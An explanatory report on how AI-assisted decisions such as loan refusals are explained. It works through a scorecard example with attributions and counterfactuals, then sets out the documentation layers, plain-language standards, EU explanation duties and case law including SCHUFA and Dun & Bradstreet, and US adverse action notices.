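# Explaining AI decisions in plain language: what adequate documentation requires

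## What is explained, to whom, and in which documents

Banks, employers, hospitals and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide, or to advise the staff who decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, an intensive-care bed or a benefit. An explanation of such a decision is an account, usually in writing, of how the outcome came about. Its most obvious reader is the affected person, the individual the decision is about. The employee who checks the system's output, the auditor, the regulator and the judge may each also have a legal, contractual or professional right to some version of it. Anyone with such a right is an authorised recipient, and much of the difficulty in this field arises because these recipients need different things.

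People use the word "explanation" for two different accounts. A *decision explanation* covers one case, such as why a lender refused a particular applicant. *System documentation* covers what the system is for, how its builders tested it and where it fails. A refused applicant can't learn from the lender's test records which of her figures counted against her, and accurate refusal letters, however many, won't show whether the system does worse for people over sixty. An accurate explanation of a past decision stays accurate, but system documentation becomes outdated when the system changes, so every release (a version in actual use, including a substantial change to an earlier one) needs its own documentation.

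Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, the organisation that builds an AI system is its provider, and the one that uses it to make decisions is its deployer. One firm can be both. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, observe that the Act places its duties on these two organisations and largely relies on them to look after everyone else.

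### One refused loan

A small invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A lender scores applicants on three features, a feature being one item of input data about a person:

Score = 20 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 40 × debt ratio − 6 × missed payments

The debt ratio is the share of income spent repaying debt. The lender approves anyone who scores 24 or more. One applicant has an income of 40 (thousand), a debt ratio of 0.40 and one missed payment. Her score is 20 + 20 − 16 − 6 = 18, so the lender refuses her.

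Anyone with the formula can check that by hand, which makes the scorecard an *interpretable model*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define interpretability as how far a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. A *black-box model* is too complex for that, so a separate method has to explain its outputs. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a black-box system for detecting payment fraud that uses 250 decision trees, each up to six levels deep, to score payments on 87 features. It does this about 4.2 million times a day, with 200 milliseconds to both score and explain each payment.

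The line between the two depends partly on what people can follow. A formula like the lender's but with a thousand terms would be just as simple in form, yet too long to be of use to anybody. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made this point about linear models generally in *Why Should I Trust You?* They added that the reader matters too, since a machine-learning specialist may be able to follow a small network of probabilities, while a lay person might prefer a short list of weighted items.

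### Which features counted, and by how much

Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. That is true in a sense, but a refused applicant probably wants to know what counted against her rather than see a formula. A *feature attribution* addresses this by assigning each feature a share of the model's output.

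The shares need a starting point. Take an average applicant with an income of 44, a debt ratio of 0.25 and no missed payments, who scores 20 + 22 − 10 − 0 = 32. The refused applicant is 14 points below. For a formula that only adds terms up, each feature's share of the gap is its weight times the distance between her value and the average one:

- income: 0.5 × (40 − 44) = −2
- debt ratio: −40 × (0.40 − 0.25) = −6
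- missed payments: −6 × (1 − 0) = −6

These sum to −14, the full change from 32 to 18. SHAP, the attribution method Lundberg and Lee introduced, gives the same values for this kind of model if one treats the features as independent.

SHAP is more useful where features interact. In outline, it starts from the average prediction, adds the applicant's actual values one at a time, and measures how far the prediction moves at each step. The movement can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Suppose the lender took a further 4 points off anyone with both a debt ratio above 0.30 and a missed payment. In any single order, whichever of those two features was added last would be assigned all 4 points, but averaging assigns 2 points to each. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee showed that it is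 the only additive attribution with three properties they thought desirable, one of which is that the shares add up to the model's actual output.

LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, produces the same kind of answer in a different way. It generates many variations on the case, runs the black-box model on each, gives more weight to the variations closest to the real case, and fits a small, readable model to the results. People can then read the small model's weights instead of trying to read the large model. In the loan example, applying LIME to the three raw figures would roughly reproduce the lender's own weights, because the scorecard is already as simple as the model LIME fits.

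These numbers mean little without the reference point they are measured from. If we compare the same woman with someone who also earns 40 but has a debt ratio of 0.25 and no missed payments, her attributions become 0, −6 and −6. Income no longer contributes to the explanation, although nothing about her or the model has changed. Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that anyone reporting an attribution should also report its reference point.

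### What would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions without conveying a model's internal logic to a lay reader. Their own example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. In the scorecard case three single changes would each have brought the applicant to exactly 24, with everything else held constant:

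- no missed payment instead of one
- a debt ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.40
- an income of 52 instead of 40

Her income had the smallest attribution, yet changing it alone would have been enough to reach the cut-off. These results are consistent because attributions measure distance from the average applicant, while counterfactuals measure distance from the cut-off. Bringing her income up to the average of 44 would have raised her score only to 20.

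The lender has to decide which of the three changes to suggest to her. Wachter and colleagues start from the smallest change that would alter the decision, but "smallest" has no obvious meaning when income is in thousands, debt is a ratio and missed payments are a count. They suggest giving several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. She cannot undo a missed payment. She might pay down debt or get a 30% raise, though the raise is not entirely up to her. An income of 46 together with a debt ratio of 0.325 also reaches 24, and this combination may be the most realistic advice.

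Attributions and counterfactuals are useful only if they are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the output. A letter that attributed the refusal to a recent change of address would be unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible, because the scorecard has no such feature. With an interpretable model, one can check a stated reason by redoing the calculation, but an explanation of a black-box model is normally an approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that complete faithfulness generally requires the full model, and aimed for explanations that are faithful for inputs close to the case being explained. How well such methods achieve even this is a separate question.

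An explanation can be faithful to the model even when the decision is wrong. Suppose a lender rejects a loan application because of a missed payment that belongs to another customer with the same name. "You had one missed payment" accurately describes what the scorecard did, but the lender should have approved the loan. *Contestability* is the applicant's ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. For that, she also needs the data the lender held about her and somewhere to send the correction.

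### What each recipient has to be able to do

Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the affected person: understanding why the decision was made, contesting it, and seeing what to change next time. A single notice can serve all three, but it needs different sentences to do so. The counterfactual about debt, for example, helps with a future application but not with contesting a data error. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, add that contesting a decision often requires information about legal rights, which no attribution contains.

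The staff member reviewing an output has to decide whether to follow it. Hummel and colleagues examine a system that predicts how much longer an intensive-care patient will need to stay. The dangerous error is a short prediction for a very sick patient, and the explanation has to help the clinician catch that error while still relying on the system when it is right. In the payment-fraud system, analysts need feature-level reasons so that they can override a block quickly and correctly. The physicians whom Mansi and colleagues discuss also want to know their own legal position if a patient comes to harm after they follow or reject a recommendation.

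The deployer makes its choices earlier, about the system as a whole. Under Recital 72 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider's information should help deployers choose the right system, learn its intended and precluded uses, and use it correctly. The corresponding article, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires instructions that cover, among other things, expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, and human oversight measures. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed as high-risk in Annex III, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

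An auditor has to test the provider's statements against the system, and so needs enough information to repeat the tests. The auditor isn't always an outsider. Hummel and colleagues point out that, under the Act, an independent body assesses some systems, while the providers of others may assess themselves, which gives the developer a role somewhat like the regulator's. Regulators themselves must be able to reconstruct a particular decision long after it was made, so the fraud system needs logs that reveal any tampering.

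A court has to decide who is responsible, and it relies on lawyers being able to find out what happened. Mansi and colleagues think this may require access to proprietary information about the algorithms, models and data. They cite research on public defenders who had performance evaluations of forensic software but still struggled to build a case, partly because they could not work out how it was developed or used. They also cite a finding that judges do not find standard counterfactuals intuitive. A document that works well for an applicant may therefore be of little use to her lawyer.

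### Five documents, in layers

Organisations meet these needs with a handful of document types. The names vary, but for the loan scorecard the set would look roughly like this:

| Document | Main readers | Contents in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision notice | Affected person | The refusal; the three figures used; what counted against her; what would have reached 24; how to correct an error or ask for a review |
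| Instructions for use | Deployer and its reviewing staff | Which loans the scorecard is for; how often it is wrong, and for whom; when to override it |
| Technical file, with logs | Auditor, regulator, court | The weights and the data behind them; test results; the stored inputs and score for this applicant |
| Model card or system card | Prospective deployers, researchers, the public | A short summary of purpose, test results and known limits, for the model alone or for the whole system around it |
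| Public register entry | Anyone | That the system exists, who provides it and what it is for |

Only the decision notice is a decision explanation. The logs record individual cases, and a regulator or court would use them to check the notice. The other documents are system documentation.

One reason not to give everyone all the documentation is that they wouldn't necessarily get the explanation they need. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods, argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible after-the-fact explanation automatically meets a recipient's need. An applicant who was handed the technical file would have the information but would find little in it that explained the decision to them.

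Deployers also have reasons to withhold detail. Wachter and colleagues name trade secrets, the privacy of others and the risk that people will game the system. All three apply even to a three-line scorecard. A competitor could copy the weights, the data behind them consist of other customers' records, and an applicant who knew exactly how much the debt ratio mattered could temporarily move a debt to a relative. These are reasons not to publish the technical file, but they are much weaker reasons not to show it to a regulator or a court that can keep it confidential, so different readers get different levels of access.

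Layering can give the thinnest document to the person with the most at stake. Mansi and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to make explanations useful to the professionals who buy and use their systems, but no such incentive for the people affected by the decisions. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) distinguishes the evidence behind an explanation from the way someone communicates it. The wording can differ between layers, but the evidence should stay the same. If the notice gives a debt ratio of 0.40, the log that the regulator opens two years later should also show 0.40.

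### Plain language is a matter of what readers manage to do

The international standard for plain language is ISO 24495-1, published in June 2023. ISO's *Plain language* defines plain language as communication whose "wording, structure and design are so clear" that its intended audience can easily find, understand and use the information they need. A federation of plain-language bodies had already adopted this wording in Antwerp in 2014 (International Plain Language Federation, *What is plain language?*).

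A text is in plain language if its intended readers can find and use what they need. A technical file full of statistics can therefore be in plain language for auditors. When a document's audiences have conflicting needs, ISO gives priority to the primary one, so a refusal notice should suit the applicant before it suits the lender's lawyers. Writers should leave out what readers don't need, but they may not hide what readers need to know, which limits how far a lender can shorten a notice for clarity.

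Organisations often use a readability formula instead, since software can calculate the score in a second. ISO does not rely on such formulas, which it calls "mechanical measures". *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, from the US government health agency AHRQ, explains their limits. The usual formulas turn average word length and sentence length into a school grade. They ignore whether the words are familiar to the reader and whether the content is in a sensible order, and different formulas can put the same text several grades apart. AHRQ still finds them useful as a warning, because a very high grade is a good reason to check the text for long words and tangled sentences.

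Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Six of the eight had a correlation below 0.3 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Flesch-Kincaid, the most popular in the research they surveyed, had a correlation of 0.16, and the best formula reached 0.37. Readers gave one summary 4.05 out of 5, while most formulas put it at college level or above, probably because of terms like "acute respiratory distress syndrome", which the text then explained. The exact figures may not carry over to refusal letters, because the study used science summaries and its readers rated ease without taking a comprehension test. The reason for the mismatch probably applies to refusal letters too, since a formula that counts syllables doesn't account for definitions.

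A readability formula can also give a good grade to an unhelpful explanation. It would grade "Your score was 18. You need 24." as very easy because the words and sentences are short, but the refused applicant can do almost nothing with that information. According to ISO, following the guidelines on content, structure and wording makes success likely, but the only way to be sure is evaluation, which the standard defines as assessing how well readers find, understand and use the information. For the loan notice, that would mean giving it to people like the applicant and checking whether they can identify the figures that counted against her, name a change that would have led to approval, and start a correction if the missed payment was not hers.

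## Explanation duties in European law and the rulings on them

In the European Union, a refused loan applicant can seek an explanation under three laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, and the AI Act. The laws overlap considerably, but they differ mainly in how much a human can be involved in the refusal before the duty to explain no longer applies.

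### The GDPR

The GDPR puts its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. For a loan, the controller is normally the lender, which the AI Act calls the deployer, but a credit agency that scores the applicant is also a controller. The Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the most important on the subject so far, reproduces the relevant articles.

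Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, and recitals create no duties by themselves.

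Articles 13 to 15 set out the duties to inform. A controller that collects data from the person (Article 13) or obtains it elsewhere (Article 14) must tell her, without being asked, that it makes decisions of this kind. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the processing could mean for her. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to the same information on request, so she can write to the lender after the refusal. Article 12 requires all this information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and to use clear and plain language.

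If the scorecard refuses our applicant automatically, the lender must give her a general explanation when she applies and an answer if she asks later. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether that answer had to explain her own refusal or only how the scorecard works.

### When a person takes part in the decision

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap. Suppose the lender's software shows the score of 18 to a loan officer, who reads the file and decides, instead of sending the refusal itself. If the officer really weighs the case, Article 22 no longer applies, and the lender can argue that it no longer has to explain the logic. Just clicking "confirm" would not count as weighing the case. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), proposed in 2025 that the human assessor must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must exercise that authority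 when the case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers only credit, but it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The consumer can then ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. The directive groups these together as a right to human intervention, so a person at the lender has to handle her request.

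Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, requires the deployer to give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except safety systems for critical infrastructure, even if a human made the decision. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

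Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the same right. The GDPR therefore takes precedence for fully automated refusals, and the Consumer Credit Directive probably covers most of the remaining credit cases. Article 86 would more typically apply to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after looking at a ranking produced by AI.

The AI Act is also limited to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. If the lender's staff picked the scorecard's three weights themselves, the formula may not be an AI system. The applicant could still use the GDPR, which is not limited to AI systems.

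Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply the instructions for use described earlier. It does not directly entitle the applicant to anything.

| Provision | Who owes it, and to whom | Trigger | What the recipient should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Controller to the affected person, unprompted | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, and the significance and likely consequences |
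| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the affected person, on request | The same | The same, which since 2025 includes how the controller actually used her data to reach the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) | Creditor to the consumer, on request | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision |
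| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person, on request | A significant decision based on the output of an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| AI Act Article 13 | Provider to the deployer | Supplying a high-risk system | Instructions for use, and output the deployer can interpret |

### What applies in December 2026

The GDPR duties apply in full. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which a controller may automate decisions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the proposal was still under negotiation when the AI part of the same package became law in July 2026.

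The Consumer Credit Directive required member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. Because it is a directive, the applicant's right depends on what her country has enacted, and some countries were late in enacting their versions. The Dutch data protection authority was still commenting on a draft decree on 21 April 2026 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet*, 2026).

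The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them a few days before that date. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in the technical standards and in setting up the national bodies responsible for supervision and assessment. The rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 13 was also postponed, so for now no provider has a duty under the Act to supply instructions for use.

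The Omnibus did not expressly postpone Article 86. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the official consolidated text shows no change to it. Formally, people have had this right since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 probably helps almost nobody yet. It depends on the rules in Chapter III, Section 1 that classify a system as high-risk, and the legislature postponed those rules to December 2027. Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before that date, unless the design changes significantly from then on. Taken literally, this would free deployers of every system in use in December 2026 from Article 86 until a later redesign, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

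A court could still take the opposite view, because the legislators left Article 86 off their list of sections to delay. A deployer that refused an explanation on these grounds would take some risk, though less than an applicant who relied on Article 86 alone.

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them, but this duty has been postponed, so a person might not know to ask for an explanation. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists the duty as having a grace period.

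### Whether the right existed at all

Because the AI Act mostly does not apply, the duty to explain depends on what Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR mean. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate in 2016, when they wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 reply that the GDPR contains no such right.

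They argued from a close reading of the text. The European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding part, but after the negotiations it remained only in recital 71. Controllers must give the information required by Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain the data, before there is any decision to explain, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same wording, and they thought it should mean the same thing. On this view, people had a right to some documentation of the system, but not to an explanation of a particular decision.

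Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed the same year. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights under the GDPR, and that explaining a system and explaining a decision are less distinct than they seem. If our applicant knows how the scorecard works and has her own three figures, she can work out her result. Knowing how the system works would help her much less if it were a model with 250 decision trees.

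BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) quotes Margot Kaminski's 2019 point that what people need to see depends on the right they want to exercise. Someone who wants to correct an error has to see the error, while someone who wants to complain of discrimination has to see which factors counted in the decision.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decided

Before the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain, it had to decide whether a company could avoid giving one by arguing that it only supplied scores. A lender had turned down a woman after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, supplied a negative score for her. When she asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA told her the number and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only sent scores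 to its clients, who made the decisions themselves.

In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the agency's client "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, refusing or ending a contract. The duty to explain therefore falls on the agency, which knows the method. The Court saw that otherwise the agency could say it had not decided anything and the lender could say it didn't know how the score came about, so neither would owe her much.

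How strongly a lender draws on a score is a question of fact, and an applicant will rarely have evidence about it. The judgment also did not settle what SCHUFA had to include in its answer. A court in Vienna had already asked the Court of Justice about that, but the Court had put the Vienna case on hold until it decided the SCHUFA case.

### The ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused to give or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month to a customer whom the judgment calls CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to which she could not afford the contract.

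CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. The company appealed, claiming a trade secret. The company had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was too little for her to understand the score, and that the company had not properly justified withholding the rest. After that decision became final, CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

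She sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company would have to disclose, and the expert came back with a demanding list:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

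According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but according to the assessment the phone company used, she was apparently unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court therefore suspected that the explanation was untrue, and asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" has to include.

The Court first compared the language versions of Article 15. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for "useful" information and the Romanian for "relevant" information. The Spanish and Polish versions are closer to "significant", and the German and English words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court decided that these meanings are complementary and that the information has to satisfy all of them. It treated "logic" the same way. The Czech and Polish texts use words for "procedure" and "principles", which the Court used in the central phrase of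 its ruling.

The Court relied more on the purpose of the right. A person can contest an automated decision under Article 22(3), but she can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded from this and recital 71 that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for her. Even if the mechanism is complex, the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data so that she can understand which of her data were used in the decision.

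The Court held that handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. For our applicant, this rules out forty pages of process description. It also rules out a letter that merely prints the scorecard's formula, at least if she would find it complex. The Court objected to the "mere" communication of a formula, so the judgment leaves a lender free to attach one to a proper explanation.

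The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had promoted even though they were sceptical about the right itself. A sentence such as "with a debt ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.40, we would have approved the loan" fits the Court's description well. But the Court said only that a national court *could* accept such an explanation, not that one is required or will always be enough. A lender would be unwise to send that sentence without also naming the data it used.

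The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible reason that played no part in the score would not meet it, however clearly the company wrote it. The judges did not have to answer the technical question of whether the available methods can meet this requirement for a black-box model. On the contradiction in CK's case, they held that she can obtain the credit profile that the phone company received, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why it differed from what she was told.

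### How much the judgment settled

The Court decided the main point against the sceptics. A binding article gives people a right to an explanation of the result as well as the system. The reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles, since the Court judged the information by what the person needs to do with it.

The right remains about as narrow as the sceptics said. It applies to Article 22 decisions, so a genuine human assessment can still take a case outside it, subject to SCHUFA. The Court also said little about verification, which was the Vienna court's main concern. CK may check that the company holds correct data about her, but the judgment gives her no general right to the materials she would need to check the explanation itself. Metikoš (2025), who annotated the judgment for a Dutch privacy journal, called it a "Pyrrhic Victory" for contesting AI in the title of a related post.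 This criticism has some merit, because a customer who can't rerun the score has to take the company's plain-language explanation on trust, and CK had already received one explanation that appeared to be false.

Courts have nevertheless applied the right to explanation. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines of April 2026 cover the content, timing and presentation of explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026).

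### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's objection deserves consideration because a credit agency's method is most of what it has to sell. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A good scoring formula can meet all three conditions. Disclosing some of what the Vienna expert wanted would also have exposed other customers' data, which the comparison scores are based on.

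A letter that helps the applicant can also reveal a lot about the lender's model. Our applicant was 6 points short of the cut-off, and any one of three changes would have given her those points. A competitor who read all three in one letter would know that a missed payment counts as much as 0.15 of debt ratio or 12 thousand of income. If the competitor also knew that the lender simply adds up these three figures, it could predict every decision the lender makes. One letter would reveal far less about a model with hundreds of interacting features, so this argument is strongest for the simplest models.

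The Court ruled that controllers can't withhold all information on grounds of secrecy. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the allegedly protected material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law rules this out, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state can't fix the result in advance.

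This seems a sensible compromise. Staff of data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy, so a company can disclose its formula to them without making it public. But the process is slow. CK won a final judgment in 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice sent her case back to the court in Vienna to determine what information she was entitled to. Few people would go through this for a 10-euro phone contract, so a company that expects customers to give up has little to lose by claiming a trade secret.

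### The deployer owes the explanation, the provider has the evidence

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet calculated their scores themselves, so the Court could direct the applicant to the company that had the answers. Many lenders instead buy or license a model from a software company and run it on their own applicants' data. The software company then makes no decision about any applicant, even if the lender relies heavily on the score, so the reasoning in SCHUFA doesn't apply to it. The lender is the controller under the GDPR, the creditor under the Consumer Credit Directive and the deployer under Article 86. It owes affected people every explanation that the table above lists for them, though it may not have seen the model's weights, training data or test results.

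How much a lender can explain without the provider's help depends on the kind of explanation. A lender that can run the model can find a counterfactual without knowing the provider's secrets, by changing the debt ratio and checking whether the refusal turns into an approval. It can also say which of the applicant's data the model used. It can't say much about why missed payments count as heavily as they do, or whether the model makes more mistakes about people like the applicant. If the provider has changed the model since the refusal and kept no copy of the old version, the lender may not even be able to repeat the calculation.

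Article 13 of the AI Act will narrow the gap somewhat. The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, any capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. They must also describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect and interpret the system's logs. Because of the words "where applicable", a provider could decide that its system has no such capability, but it would still have the general duty to make the output interpretable. Until December 2027, a lender can rely only on its contract, so it needs to ask for reasons, logs and old model versions before it signs.

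The trade-secret procedure has the same weak point, because it depends on the controller holding the secret and being able to pass it to the authority. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can also demand information from a *processor*, a company that handles personal data on the controller's behalf. This would include a provider that hosts and runs the model for the lender. A provider that delivered the software and never handles applicants' data is neither controller nor processor, and these powers don't clearly reach it.

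### What consumer organisations want

BEUC, which represents more than 40 consumer organisations from over 30 European countries, wants official guidelines on Article 86. Its January 2026 paper is based on the idea that an explanation should give people what they need to complain. A person would first ask the deployer for an explanation and, if the answer pointed to a breach of the AI Act, complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time.

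The last proposal seems the easiest to justify. CK spent years dealing with a company that neither explained itself nor properly said why it wouldn't, and a deadline for a reasoned refusal would at least have given her something to appeal early on. Unprompted explanations would help the many people who don't know they can ask. They would mean more work for deployers, though a lender that already sends a refusal letter would perhaps only need to add a paragraph.

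BEUC thinks an explanation should let a consumer recognise, for instance, that a system used biased data, that nobody validated it properly or that human oversight was missing. This goes further than the text of Article 86, which covers the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. BEUC bases its broader reading on *Dun & Bradstreet*, where the Court derived the content of an explanation under the GDPR from the rights it serves. The argument is reasonable, but the two laws are less alike than BEUC suggests. BEUC writes that Article 86 uses the same wording as the GDPR, but the GDPR refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations".

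In practice, a deployer may also lack validation results, and a refusal letter that covered training data, validation and oversight would not be concise. It might be better to tell the applicant why she was refused and where she can complain, and let the authority look into the validation.

### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber. The European Data Protection Board published a summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, on 8 October. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost income in both cases. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation took to the French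 regulator. The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 by making prohibited, fully automated decisions, and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account, stresses the complete absence of human intervention. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed.

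The case adds less to the law of explanation than its size might suggest. Article 13 concerns what a company tells people in advance, whereas CK's case concerned what it tells them afterwards on request. The published summaries do not describe what Uber's notices contained or what would have been enough. They also don't divide the fine between the two breaches, so they don't show how much of it was for the poor explanation. The fine may yet be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

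The drivers at least knew that something had happened to them and found an organisation to complain through. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that, in a survey for the Dutch authority, nearly two in five respondents did not know they have a right to human intervention when a system makes an important decision about them.

The rulings set a legal minimum for lenders, who can't send only a formula or refuse to explain a decision by citing trade secrecy. But the Court of Justice based its reading of "intelligible" on the wording and purpose of the GDPR, without evidence from readers. The court is surely right that most people can't use a complex formula, but it is less clear that they can use a statement of how different data would have changed the result. A lender could send a statement that satisfies a court and still leaves the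 applicant with no idea which of her figures to check.

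## Notices of reasons in the United States, Britain and Canada

A lender in the United States must give a refused applicant the reasons for the decision, whether a scorecard, a neural network or a loan officer made it. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, four decades before lawyers began arguing about a right to explanation in Europe. The lender states the reasons in a letter called an *adverse action notice*, which is usually short and uses much standard wording.

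### What the American notice must contain

The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes with an official commentary. *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A written refusal must include either the specific reasons or a statement that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has another 30 days to reply.

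The regulation requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for their decision. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Each reason must describe a factor the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

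The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

When a lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons it gives must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score fell in a grey band and a loan officer then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender therefore can't avoid the duty to explain a refusal by adding a human reviewer, as it sometimes can under the GDPR.

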